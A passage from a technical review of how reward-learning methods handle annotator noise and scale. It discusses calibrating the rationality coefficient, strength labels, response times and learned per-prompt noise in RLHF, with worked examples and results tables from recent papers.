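In the study with real feedback, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, but no stop commands. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the robot moved six steps a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on one reward at a time, after fitting the coefficients to feedback on the other four.

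Using fitted values of β instead of the default of 1 significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. These results support fitting β, but they do not establish how much noisier the demonstrations were, because the paper plots the regret without listing the participants' fitted values.

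The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values are too small if the test treated the trials as independent. All participants gave their demonstrations before their comparisons, so practice may have contributed to the difference, and a better controller might have eliminated it.

### Whether the coefficient carries over

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. But the grid experiments fix the size of the rewards, as Chen and Liu did for lotteries, so enough varied choices about an unknown reward would also determine β. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option, which would require averaging over the possible rewards. An analyst who needs only the ratio between two coefficients could estimate it from attributes that both kinds of feedback share, as transport researchers did. Calibration has the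 advantage of working with few queries.

The main weakness of calibrating with a stated reward is that following one is easier than working out what one wants. The participants could see the value of every colour on the screen, whereas a person teaching a household robot has to decide how much a tidy kitchen is worth compared with a quiet one. If that uncertainty makes their feedback noisier, the calibrated coefficient will be too high, which is usually more harmful than setting it too low. Calibrating annotators of chatbot answers poses the same problem. A test with a fixed marking scheme would measure how consistently they follow the scheme, and they may be less consistent when they use their own judgment.

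The coefficient may also change with the reward. In the simulations, the best-fitting β for optimistic and pessimistic demonstrators varied considerably between rewards, so a value fitted on four rewards might not suit a fifth. It was stable for short-sighted demonstrators, but when they were extremely short-sighted, every candidate reward explained their behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could identify the true reward.

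### Later work on several kinds of feedback

Later experiments have covered more kinds of feedback but have mostly simulated the people giving it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated six kinds of feedback for ten simulated walking, manipulation and driving tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. They added noise of roughly comparable size to each kind.

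In two walking tasks, noise weakened the correlation between the learned and true rewards more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. For demonstrations, the correlation was lower to begin with but changed less. A high correlation did not reliably lead to good performance. Moderate noise sometimes improved the robots' final performance, especially with corrections, and descriptions were vulnerable to noise in one swimming task.

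These results show how well each kind of feedback tolerates a given amount of noise, but not how much noise people produce when giving it. Descriptions might be robust in the simulation but so hard for people to write that they contain far more errors. Metz and colleagues therefore call for studies with human participants to find realistic noise levels for each kind.

They also combined the six kinds by training a reward model on each and averaging the predictions. The average performed as well as the best single kind in one walking task but no better than the average kind in another. In preliminary experiments, they had to normalise the models' outputs, which differed in size. Normalising can undo the shrinkage that noise causes, but it also gives an unreliable source as much influence as a reliable one.

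*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) again takes β to be infinite. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most with five queries, but comparisons did so with unlimited queries. The ranking reversed here with the amount of data, whereas the reversal Ghosal and colleagues found depends on noise. A robot that relied on either ranking alone could therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

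The amount of each kind of feedback also matters for pooling. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward from four kinds of feedback, and its grid experiments use one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. With counts like these, moderately overestimating the coefficient for stops could make them outweigh the demonstration.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a simulated robot's movements. Robots trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings. Participants often gave different ratings to movements with similar true rewards. This could be noise, but they may also have cared about something the true reward didn't measure, such as smoothness. The study used only ratings, so it cannot show whether people are more consistent when they rate, compare or demonstrate.

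A single coefficient β for each kind of feedback may be too coarse, since some comparisons are harder than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one comparison to the next, according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. This requires predicting the reliability of each comparison, which Ghosal and colleagues could not have done from their 20 calibration answers.

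## Ratings, strength labels and response times collected with a choice

Besides picking the better of two responses, an annotator can rate each one from 1 to 7 or say how much better the winner is, and researchers can record how long the choice takes. Any of these could indicate the size of the value gap and so provide the second measurement needed to estimate scale separately. But ratings, labels and times contain noise too, and annotators differ in how they use ratings and labels and in how quickly they decide.

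### Ratings and choices for the same responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and choices separately for the same answers. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. In one format, annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7. In the other, which the paper calls ranking, they saw two answers and chose one or called them equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo did most of the labelling, and people labelled a smaller sample. The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into a choice, or a tie if the ratings were equal, and checked whether it matched the direct choice.

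The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of these disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the formats favoured opposite answers in only 14.2%.

People often disagree within one format, so the 59.4% also needs a benchmark. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With the same scoring, ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time. This rough comparison suggests that changing the format adds little to the disagreement already found within one format. Noise would also explain why the inconsistent pairs were closer in perceived quality than the consistent ones. A few cases look less like noise. In one, annotators who compared two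 answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated the answers separately marked it down for its density, a reversal that a difference in scale cannot explain.

The format also affected the evaluation of trained models. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges evaluated the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between answers, selection raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings model and to 45.1% with the choices model. When they rated answers separately, the win rate rose by 5.0 points with the ratings model and 4.3 points with the choices model. The 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that training on ratings did better under this format, since a win rate over 553 instructions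 has a standard error of about 2 points.

These percentages don't show whether ratings and choices share a scale, but the Swait–Louviere test could, because both formats cover the same pairs. A developer could also use ratings to compare the scales of two groups of annotators, by measuring the quality gap between the answers they choose from. Suppose a separate panel rates the answers. When one answer is rated a point higher, the first group chooses it 70% of the time and the second group 60%. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41, so the first group's scale is about twice the second's. This estimate assumes that both groups value what the panel valued and judge the same kinds of pairs.

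### Margins, weights and soft labels

A strength label records in one answer which response an annotator prefers and by how much. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses on a five-point scale and then say which was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could reject both responses but could not declare a tie. Most pairs had at least three usable labels. The team averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, discarded pairs where even these differed widely or averaged about zero (no clear preference), and kept 7,118 pairs.

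Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The paper compares three losses:

plain loss = −log σ(Δ)

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, pushes the scores further apart when the label is stronger. The scaled loss counts a "much better" record three times. For a "much better" record with a score difference Δ of 2, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.38.

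Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with each loss, starting either from a general language model or from a reward model already trained on the helpfulness ratings. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

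The scaled loss did best in both columns and was the only one to improve on the ratings model, which scored 93.0. But the differences are small, and the table gives no error bars. The averages also combine gains and losses. When training started from the language model, the scaled loss beat the plain one on safety (93.2 against 90.5) but did worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9). When the team used the three losses to train language models directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, the results on two of three benchmarks differed by less than the sampling error.

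Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose turning the label into a probability instead. They point out that the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of strength but treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. In their method, a label becomes a number Z between 0 and 1. It might be 1 if the first response is better, 0.75 if it is slightly better and 0.5 for a tie. If D is the first response's score minus the second's, the loss is

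−Z log σ(D) − (1 − Z) log σ(−D).

The method assumes that the average of Z for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. For example, if 80% prefer it, 60% of the labels could be "better" and 40% ties. Under this assumption, finer labels don't change what a model would learn from unlimited data, but they make overfitting less likely. In the experiments, finer labels improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some ties helped.

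The assumption holds only if annotators use the labels without bias, however many levels there are. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a common meaning, but annotators must then predict other people's opinions as well as report their own.

### One label, several meanings

Without such a definition, people use the labels very differently. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven annotators compared videos from six generative models and marked the winner as slightly, clearly or much better. Annotator A5 chose "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons, and A7 in 62.6%. A7 judged only 147 pairs, which may have been unusually easy. But A1, one of the authors, judged the same 750 pairs as A5 and chose "much better" in 56.5% of them, so the difference between A1 and A5 cannot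 come from the videos.

A fixed margin turns this habit into a difference in reward. Suppose two annotators have the same tastes and consistency, and each prefers A to B 75% of the time. One always says "slightly better" and the other always says "much better", whichever response they choose. The table shows the gap each loss would recover from each annotator's data alone. For the soft labels, "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and "much better" as 1.

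| Loss | Always "slightly better" | Always "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Margin | 1.78 | 3.69 |
| Scaled | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Soft labels | 0.51 | 1.10 |

With a fixed margin, the second annotator's gap is about twice the first's, as if the second had twice the scale. Soft labels also create a false difference in scale, because they shrink the gap for the cautious annotator. The scaled loss gives the right gap for both annotators here, but when their data are pooled, it gives the second annotator's labels three times the weight of the first's.

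Real annotators use a mix of labels, so the distortion is smaller. If A1 and A5 both split 75–25 on a pair and used the three labels at their usual rates regardless of which response they chose, the margin loss would recover a gap of 3.20 from A1 and 2.49 from A5. Averaging several people's labels, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the distortion further, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

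Inbasekar and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the winners only for their main ranking, so labelling habits don't affect it, though differences in how consistently people pick the winner still can. In a separate regression, they use the labels as weights of 1, 2 and 3, which gives A1 39% more total weight than A5 for judging the same pairs.

A developer could instead estimate each person's threshold for using a label. If annotator k has scale sₖ and threshold cₖ, then

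P(k calls A "much better") = σ(sₖ(r_A − r_B) − cₖ).

A person who rarely says "much better" may have a high threshold for that label rather than a low scale. Estimating both the threshold and the scale requires enough labels from each person on pairs with different score gaps, and again assumes that annotators share the same scores. Strength labels can also help estimate how noisy a prompt is, if annotators use them in the same way.

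### Comparing strength within groups of similar records

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of strength signals, and only among records where that order should be meaningful. It first divides the records into groups called strata, such as all comparisons by one annotator, and then ranks the comparisons within each stratum from strongest to weakest. A5's label of "much better" would then be compared with A5's other labels and never with A1's.

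If d₁ is the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses in the strongest comparison, d₂ in the next, and so on up to dₖ, the probability of the ranking is

P(ranking) = ∏ⱼ exp(dⱼ) / (1 + Σ_{l ≥ j} exp(d_l)), for j = 1, …, k.

This is the exploded logit again, applied to comparisons instead of responses. The 1 in the denominator comes from an artificial item with a score of 0, which always ranks last. A comparison ranks above this item only if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, so the model also learns the direction of each choice. With one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(d₁), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. With two comparisons whose differences are 2 and 0.5, the model gives a probability of 45.8% to ranking the larger first and 14.5% to the reverse. The remaining probability covers cases where the annotator would have chosen the other response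 in at least one comparison.

The method requires the signal to rise with the true gap within each stratum, but the shape of that relationship can differ between strata. It therefore corrects for differences in labelling habits and working speed, but not for differences in how consistently people choose, because the formula gives every stratum the same scale. If a careful group and a hurried group each judged only one kind of pair, as in the earlier example, ranking comparisons within each stratum could not reveal that the groups' scales differ.

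In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues generated choices from a Bradley–Terry model, with shorter response times for larger gaps in utility. They divided the records into five strata and multiplied the times in each by a random factor, to imitate fast and slow annotators. The plain model predicted 76.9% of test choices correctly, and ResponseRank predicted 80.8%. A version that ranked all the records together, ignoring the strata, predicted 71.0%. (The paper's text describes this version as slightly better than the plain model, but its tables show the opposite.) When all strata had the same speed, ranking the records together did no harm. Ignoring differences in how people use a strength signal can therefore make predictions less accurate than leaving the signal out.

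ResponseRank also predicted the gaps between rewards more accurately. The correlation between true and predicted gap sizes was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the plain model and 0.38 for the pooled version.

The test on real data used MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. Each pair has four annotations, which include a strength of "slight" or "clear" and the time taken. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen annotation per pair and tried three signals:

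- Agreement among the four annotators, counting a slight preference as half a clear one, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points over the plain model.
- Stated strength, compared only within one annotator's records, raised it by 0.6 points, which was not significant (p = 0.41).
- Response time, compared only among one annotator's records of similar length, did not help.

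Agreement gives the strongest result, but this does not support the idea of strata, because the researchers ranked agreement without them. That variant also had information from four people per pair, whereas the plain model had one person's choice. It matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs but nearly three times as many annotations. Agreement is a safe measure of preference strength only if different pairs get similar mixes of annotators, because careful annotators agree more often for any given gap between the two options.

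The result for stated strength was weak partly because there were only two levels. The method can rank a comparison only against one of the other level from the same annotator, and a third of the comparisons had no such match, so they contributed only their direction. Part of the benefit on MultiPref's own test set may be unrelated to strength, since models trained on randomly ordered comparisons also beat the plain model there, though not on RewardBench 2. The ranking loss probably helped them on MultiPref by reducing overfitting.

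### How decision time separates value from scale

The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains why stronger preferences should produce faster choices. In this model, a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence over time. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in value between the two, with random fluctuations. The person chooses the first option when the total reaches b and the second when it reaches −b, so b is how much evidence the person needs before deciding.

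With fluctuations of standard size, the probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a scale of 2b. People who demand more evidence therefore choose more consistently. The product bv can be estimated from choices alone, but b and v can't be separated.

Time supplies the missing piece. On average, the total ends at b·tanh(bv), since it stops at b or −b with known probabilities. It also ends, on average, at the drift rate multiplied by the mean decision time. Setting the two equal gives

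mean time = (b/v)·tanh(bv).

| Boundary b | Value difference v | Share choosing the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 3.05 |

The first two rows show why a quick answer suggests a strong preference. The last two rows have the same choice share, but the cautious person with a weak preference takes four times as long as the hasty person with a strong one. When comparing different people, a slow answer may therefore indicate a higher scale instead of a smaller gap.

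Response times could in principle show whether a minority of users valued an option at −10 with a scale of 1 or at −1 with a scale of 10, which the choices discussed earlier could not. These users' mean decision time is 0.05 in the first case and 5.0 in the second.

This conclusion depends on the model's convention of setting the size of the fluctuations to 1, just as a Bradley–Terry model sets the scale to 1. If the size of the fluctuations differs between people, choices and response times determine v and b only relative to each person's own fluctuations. Someone who decides quickly and reliably may care a great deal or may process information with less noise.

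### An average preference from anonymous annotators

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to annotators who have different tastes and may each give only one answer. The goal is to estimate the average value difference, which a pooled Bradley–Terry fit generally gets wrong.

Their method first estimates the boundary b from the fastest answers. Evidence that reaches a boundary almost at once has had little time to drift, so the frequency of very short response times depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. The method then converts each person's choice and response time into an estimate of that person's value difference, taking the sign from the choice and the size from the time. When b = 1, an answer after 0.25 units of time counts as a difference of about 3, one after 0.5 units as about 1, and one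 after a full unit as about 0.16. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average is correct. When options have features, a linear regression of these estimates on the features recovers the average weights.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which the paper describes as "tantamount to assuming a common temperature in Bradley–Terry". The method therefore uses response time to correct for differences in taste but does not model differences in scale. If boundaries vary, the estimate of b approaches the smallest boundary in the population instead of the average. The paper shows that one answer per person is not enough to learn arbitrary differences in both values and boundaries. If the boundary depends on something recorded, such as the type of task or the annotation interface, Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating one boundary per group. This gives each data source a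 separate scale, identified from response times instead of the overlapping pairs that choice modellers use.

The experiments support the method under favourable conditions. In simulations that followed the model, the method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the Bradley–Terry fit levelled off. The only real data came from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and $10 later. Estimates were compared with a target, the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits to each participant. With 5,000 answers, the response-time estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the target in direction, and the pooled Bradley–Terry fit was about 6.5 degrees from it. Since each participant's fitted weights include that person's own scale, comparison with this target cannot show whether the method separates value from scale.

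### Times recorded during real annotation

The theory and the MultiPref result are compatible because the model describes the time needed to weigh two options, while MultiPref's times also include reading the responses, labelling the strength of the preference, judging several separate qualities and writing a justification. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these extra tasks hid any link between time and preference strength.

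Reading time alone is a serious problem for the estimator. With b = 1, an unnoticed delay of 0.25 units makes an answer that should count as 3 count as 1. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone but not one that varies between people. For long responses, they suggest adding a feature that captures the effect of length. Their estimate of the boundary also relies on the fastest answers, which on a labelling platform may come from people who clicked without reading.

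ResponseRank requires only that faster answers tend to indicate larger preference gaps within a stratum, not any particular model of the decision. Even under this weaker assumption, response times were not useful on MultiPref. A fairer trial of response time would let annotators read both responses first, time only the choice, and collect strength ratings and reasons afterwards. Repeating some pairs would let a developer estimate separate boundaries for individual annotators and so check the assumption of a common scale.

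## Reward models that learn the noise level of each prompt or response

A developer could also give the reward model a second output that estimates the noise. This estimate could differ for every prompt, or even every response, so nobody would have to decide in advance which tasks are hard. But annotators compare responses only within a prompt, and these comparisons do not contain enough information to learn both outputs.

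### A free constant for every prompt

Let q(x) be the noise level for prompt x, which is the inverse of the scale. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x)).

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that multiplying all of a prompt's rewards and its noise level by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suppose annotators choose the better of two answers 73.1% of the time, both for a prompt about a medicine and for one about a restaurant. The reward gap and the noise level may both be 1 for each prompt, or they may both be 1 for the restaurant prompt and both be 2 for the medical prompt. Even unlimited labels could not distinguish these cases, because no response answers both prompts.

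The answer matters because it determines how far training under a KL penalty moves the language model on one prompt compared with the other.

The heteroscedastic logit avoids the problem by assuming that features have the same weights on every prompt. A reward network that takes the prompt as input does not assume this, so it can fit noisy choices with either a high noise level or small reward gaps. Which one it learns depends on its architecture and training.

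### Two thresholds for every response

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between responses. Their starting point is the Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation d. An annotator's momentary impression of the response is a draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so

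P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network supplying the values and dispersions.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot fix the zero or the unit of these values. They state this for the whole dataset, but the same argument applies to each prompt separately. Even with the zero and the unit fixed, a prompt with one pair of responses has two unknowns (the gap and the ratio of the two dispersions) and only one choice share. By Thurstone's count, a prompt needs at least four responses, all compared with each other, to determine its unknowns. Those comparisons would still show only which responses are noisier than others, not how noisy the prompt is overall.

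Their remedy is to collect judgments of single responses as well. Each response gets two anchor labels, which record whether its quality is above a lower threshold t₁ and above a higher threshold t₂. A person might judge, for example, whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The probability of passing a threshold t is Φ((r − t)/d). If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the two passing rates, then

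d = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + d·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one in 84% of judgments and the higher one in 50%. These rates correspond to points of about 1 and 0 on the normal curve, so the noise is 1/(1 − 0) = 1 and the mean is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Another response passes in 69% and 50% of judgments. Its points are about 0.5 and 0, so its noise is 2. Its mean is also 1, since it too passes the higher threshold half the time. It falls below the lower threshold more often because impressions of it vary more.

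A Bradley–Terry model would score the second of these two responses lower than the first, although their average quality is the same. Against a reference response with a mean of 0 and a noise of 1, the first wins 76.0% of the time and the second 67.3%, which correspond to log-odds of 1.15 and 0.72.

Because the thresholds are the same for all prompts, they also give the rewards a common zero and a common unit. This works only if people hold a poem and a medical answer to the same standard. It also requires single judgments to contain the same noise as comparisons, which is doubtful when several people judge. Some people are stricter than others, which adds variation to single judgments but cancels out when one person compares two responses. If strictness varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, a response whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 appears to have one of 1.41.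 If two such responses have mean rewards 1 apart, the model would predict that people choose the better one 69.1% of the time, when they actually choose it 76.0% of the time.

Estimating the noise of one response directly would take many judgments. Telling the two example responses apart with 80% power, based on how often each passes the lower threshold, takes about 120 judgments of each. In practice, the network has to pool evidence from similar responses.

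### Anchors from other models

Fang and colleagues add two linear outputs to a language model, one for the mean and one for the variance. They train on the share of annotators who preferred each response, and add a second loss, weighted at 0.1, for predicting whether a response falls below, between or above the thresholds. They also prove that, if the anchor labels follow the model, both estimates converge to the true values at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets.

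Three of their four datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, contain human comparisons. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the scores of ten reward models stand in for ten annotators. The anchors came from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 or one of two DeepSeek-V4 language models, Pro and Flash, used as judges. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

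| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian without anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The anchored models beat the Bradley–Terry model in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gains were large on MultiPref but at most 2.7 points elsewhere. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels instead of shares matched the model with Flash anchors at 58.6%. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, no anchored model of this size beat the Bradley–Terry model by more than 1.3 points. With 8 billion parameters, the anchored models scored 80.7% to 83.1% on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, compared with 72.6% for Bradley–Terry.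 After training on HelpSteer2, the Gaussian model without anchors (88.2%) beat two of the three anchored ones. The tables have no error bars.

Fang and colleagues also used reward models trained on MultiPref to select the best of up to 64 responses and to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. Another reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results, and the anchored models did best in both tests. Selection improved further with a pessimistic score, which subtracts a multiple of d from the mean. At the 25th percentile, the two example responses would score 0.33 and −0.35. The fitted noise therefore helps to avoid responses that UltraRM rates poorly. People may disagree about these responses, or the model used for selection may simply score them inaccurately.

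The source of the anchors makes it hard to say which. The identification proof uses passing rates, but each response got only one score from each source, and the DeepSeek judges ran at temperature 0 to make their answers as repeatable as possible. The researchers then cut the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so each response either passes a threshold or fails it. A flexible enough model would fit these labels best with noise close to zero. Higher fitted noise partly reflects how hard the judge's score is to predict from the text. The human choice shares also affect the fit, but they determine only the ratio of reward gaps to noise.

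The anchors also contain new information about quality. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any of the 8-billion-parameter models, so some of the gain may come from copying a better reward model. Copying cannot explain all of the gain, because DeepSeek Flash scores only 81.7%, yet a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with its anchors reached 83.8%, compared with 79.4% for Bradley–Terry. The paper does not test a model that receives the same anchors but has its noise fixed at 1, which would separate the effect of the anchors from the effect of learning the noise.

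A threshold on Skywork's scores may not mean the same thing for different prompts, because reward models usually learn from comparisons within prompts. The DeepSeek judges rated every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factual correctness and clarity, so a threshold on their ratings has a clearer common meaning across prompts.

Human ratings would be a better source. The 1-to-7 ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected have six thresholds, and people also compared the same answers. With several ratings per answer, a developer could estimate the noise from the ratings alone and check whether it predicts how evenly people split when comparing answers. Fang and colleagues' method recovered both the mean and the noise in their simulations, where the anchor labels did come from the same noisy utilities as the choices.

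### Margins divided by a learned noise level

Khorasani and colleagues estimate one noise level per prompt and use strength labels instead of threshold judgments. Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant. The ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(G), where G is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With a constant of 0.05, G is 1 if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 more than that of the rejected one.

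A strength label sets a margin m of 1, 2 or 3, as in the margin loss for reward models. There are two ways to combine the margin with the noise level q:

advantage-only score = G/q − m

whole-residual score = (G − m)/q

Both losses are −log σ(score). Suppose the label is "better" (m = 2) and q is 2. The advantage-only score is positive when G exceeds 4, so the model has to separate the responses further on noisy prompts. The whole-residual score is positive when G exceeds 2, regardless of q, but a higher q makes the loss less sensitive to how far G is from the margin. With G = 3, the advantage-only loss is 0.97 and the whole-residual loss is 0.47. If q were 1 and G were still 3, both would be 0.31.

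The appropriate version depends on what annotators mean by a strength label. If "much better" describes the size of the difference in quality, the margin belongs in reward units, as in the whole-residual score. If it means that the difference stands out clearly from the annotator's uncertainty, the margin belongs in units of noise. Khorasani and colleagues examined HelpSteer3 pairs where all annotators but one favoured the same response. The remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their labels were weak and 100% of the time when they were stronger. As Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge, either a larger gap or a lower noise level would produce this result.

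### Fitting the noise level

Most prompts in these datasets have only one pair of responses, so Khorasani and colleagues estimate the noise in a separate stage, as a function of the prompt's features:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups, and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups, with strength margins and q = 1.
2. Use each pilot to calculate G for the comparisons in the group it did not train on.
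3. Pool these gaps and fit one small network that predicts q from the prompt, using the whole-residual loss and a penalty that pulls q towards 1.
4. Fix the network and train the final model from the original starting point, with either of the two scores.

The fitted q must lie between 0.5 and 2, and its geometric mean over the training prompts is fixed at 1. The noisiest prompt can therefore have at most four times the noise of the least noisy one. An earlier version learned q and the language model together, without fixing the mean. Most of the gaps were smaller than their margins, so raising q lowered the loss. The fitted values averaged 1.99, close to the upper limit of 2.

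The same tendency affects what the final version measures. If a pilot's gap is smaller than the margin, a larger q lowers the loss for that comparison. Suppose every annotator says that one response is much better (m = 3), but the pilot has learned a gap of only 0.5. Raising q from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 2.58 to 1.50, so the fit favours a high noise level even though the annotators agree and the error is in the pilot's gap. The shared network, the penalty and the fixed average limit this effect but do not remove it.

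Khorasani and colleagues say that the fitted scale need not be annotation noise. It may reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult task or an unclear prompt, or errors in the pilots with no clear interpretation. In their example, two prompts have the same gap and the same margin, but a fit with a fixed average still assigns them different noise levels. Differences in the fitted q alone are therefore not evidence that the noise differs.

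They also prove that differences in response length can produce differences in q. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gaps vary more on prompts where the lengths vary more. In their example, two prompts have the same margins and the same gap per token, but the prompt with more variable lengths gets the larger q. Dividing each response's log-probability change by its number of tokens removes this effect. They apply this length normalisation to the whole-residual version, both when fitting q and when training the final model.

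### When margins identify the noise

A theorem in the same paper gives the condition under which known margins determine a prompt's noise level. It assumes that the whole-residual scores themselves are known. Suppose one pair has a score of 1.0 at a margin of 1 and a score of 0.5 at a margin of 2. The gap is the same in both cases, so subtracting one score from the other eliminates it:

q = (2 − 1) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 2 and G = 2 × 1.0 + 1 = 3.

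The second score confirms the result, since (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. One score would not be enough, because a score of 1.0 at a margin of 1 fits both a noise of 1 with a gap of 2 and a noise of 2 with a gap of 3.

With several responses, the noise is identified unless the margins given by the strength labels equal the differences between some set of numbers assigned to the responses. Suppose A has a margin of 1 over B, B has a margin of 1 over C, and A has a margin of 2 over C. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces these margins, so the noise remains unknown. If all three margins are 1, no set of numbers reproduces them, and the scores determine the noise.

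In the random utility model, the scores correspond to probabilities, because A's momentary utility exceeds B's by more than m with probability σ((G − m)/q). Scores of 1.0 and 0.5 mean that A would be ahead by more than 1 in 73.1% of judgments and by more than 2 in 62.2%. This is the anchor calculation with two thresholds for the difference between two responses. Nobody has observed these percentages, and the single label in a training record isn't enough to determine either one. Even if the scores were known, the margins would meet the theorem's condition for none of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data and for only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Khorasani and colleagues therefore do not claim that the theorem justifies their estimates.

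Repeated strength labels could provide the missing percentages. Suppose that annotators say "much better" whenever their momentary impressions of the two responses differ by more than 2. In the opening example, people chose the better answer 73.1% of the time on both prompts. They would call it much better in 26.9% of judgments if the gap and the noise are both 1, and in 50% if both are 2. About 66 labels per prompt would usually be enough to detect this difference.

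Khorasani and colleagues describe an exact model of this kind but do not fit it. They note that it requires the boundaries between labels to be the same for every prompt. If annotators put the boundary for "much better" at 1 for medical answers, they would call the better answer "much better" half the time even if the gap and the noise were both 1.

### Win rates and the constant-noise control

The main experiments trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model compared their answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The table gives win rates against that model, with ties counted as half a win, on separate sets of 400 and 800 prompts. SimPO is an earlier method that also uses length normalisation, but it doesn't use strength labels or learned noise.

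| Method | 1B, 400 prompts | 1B, 800 prompts | 8B, 400 prompts | 8B, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins, q = 1 | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
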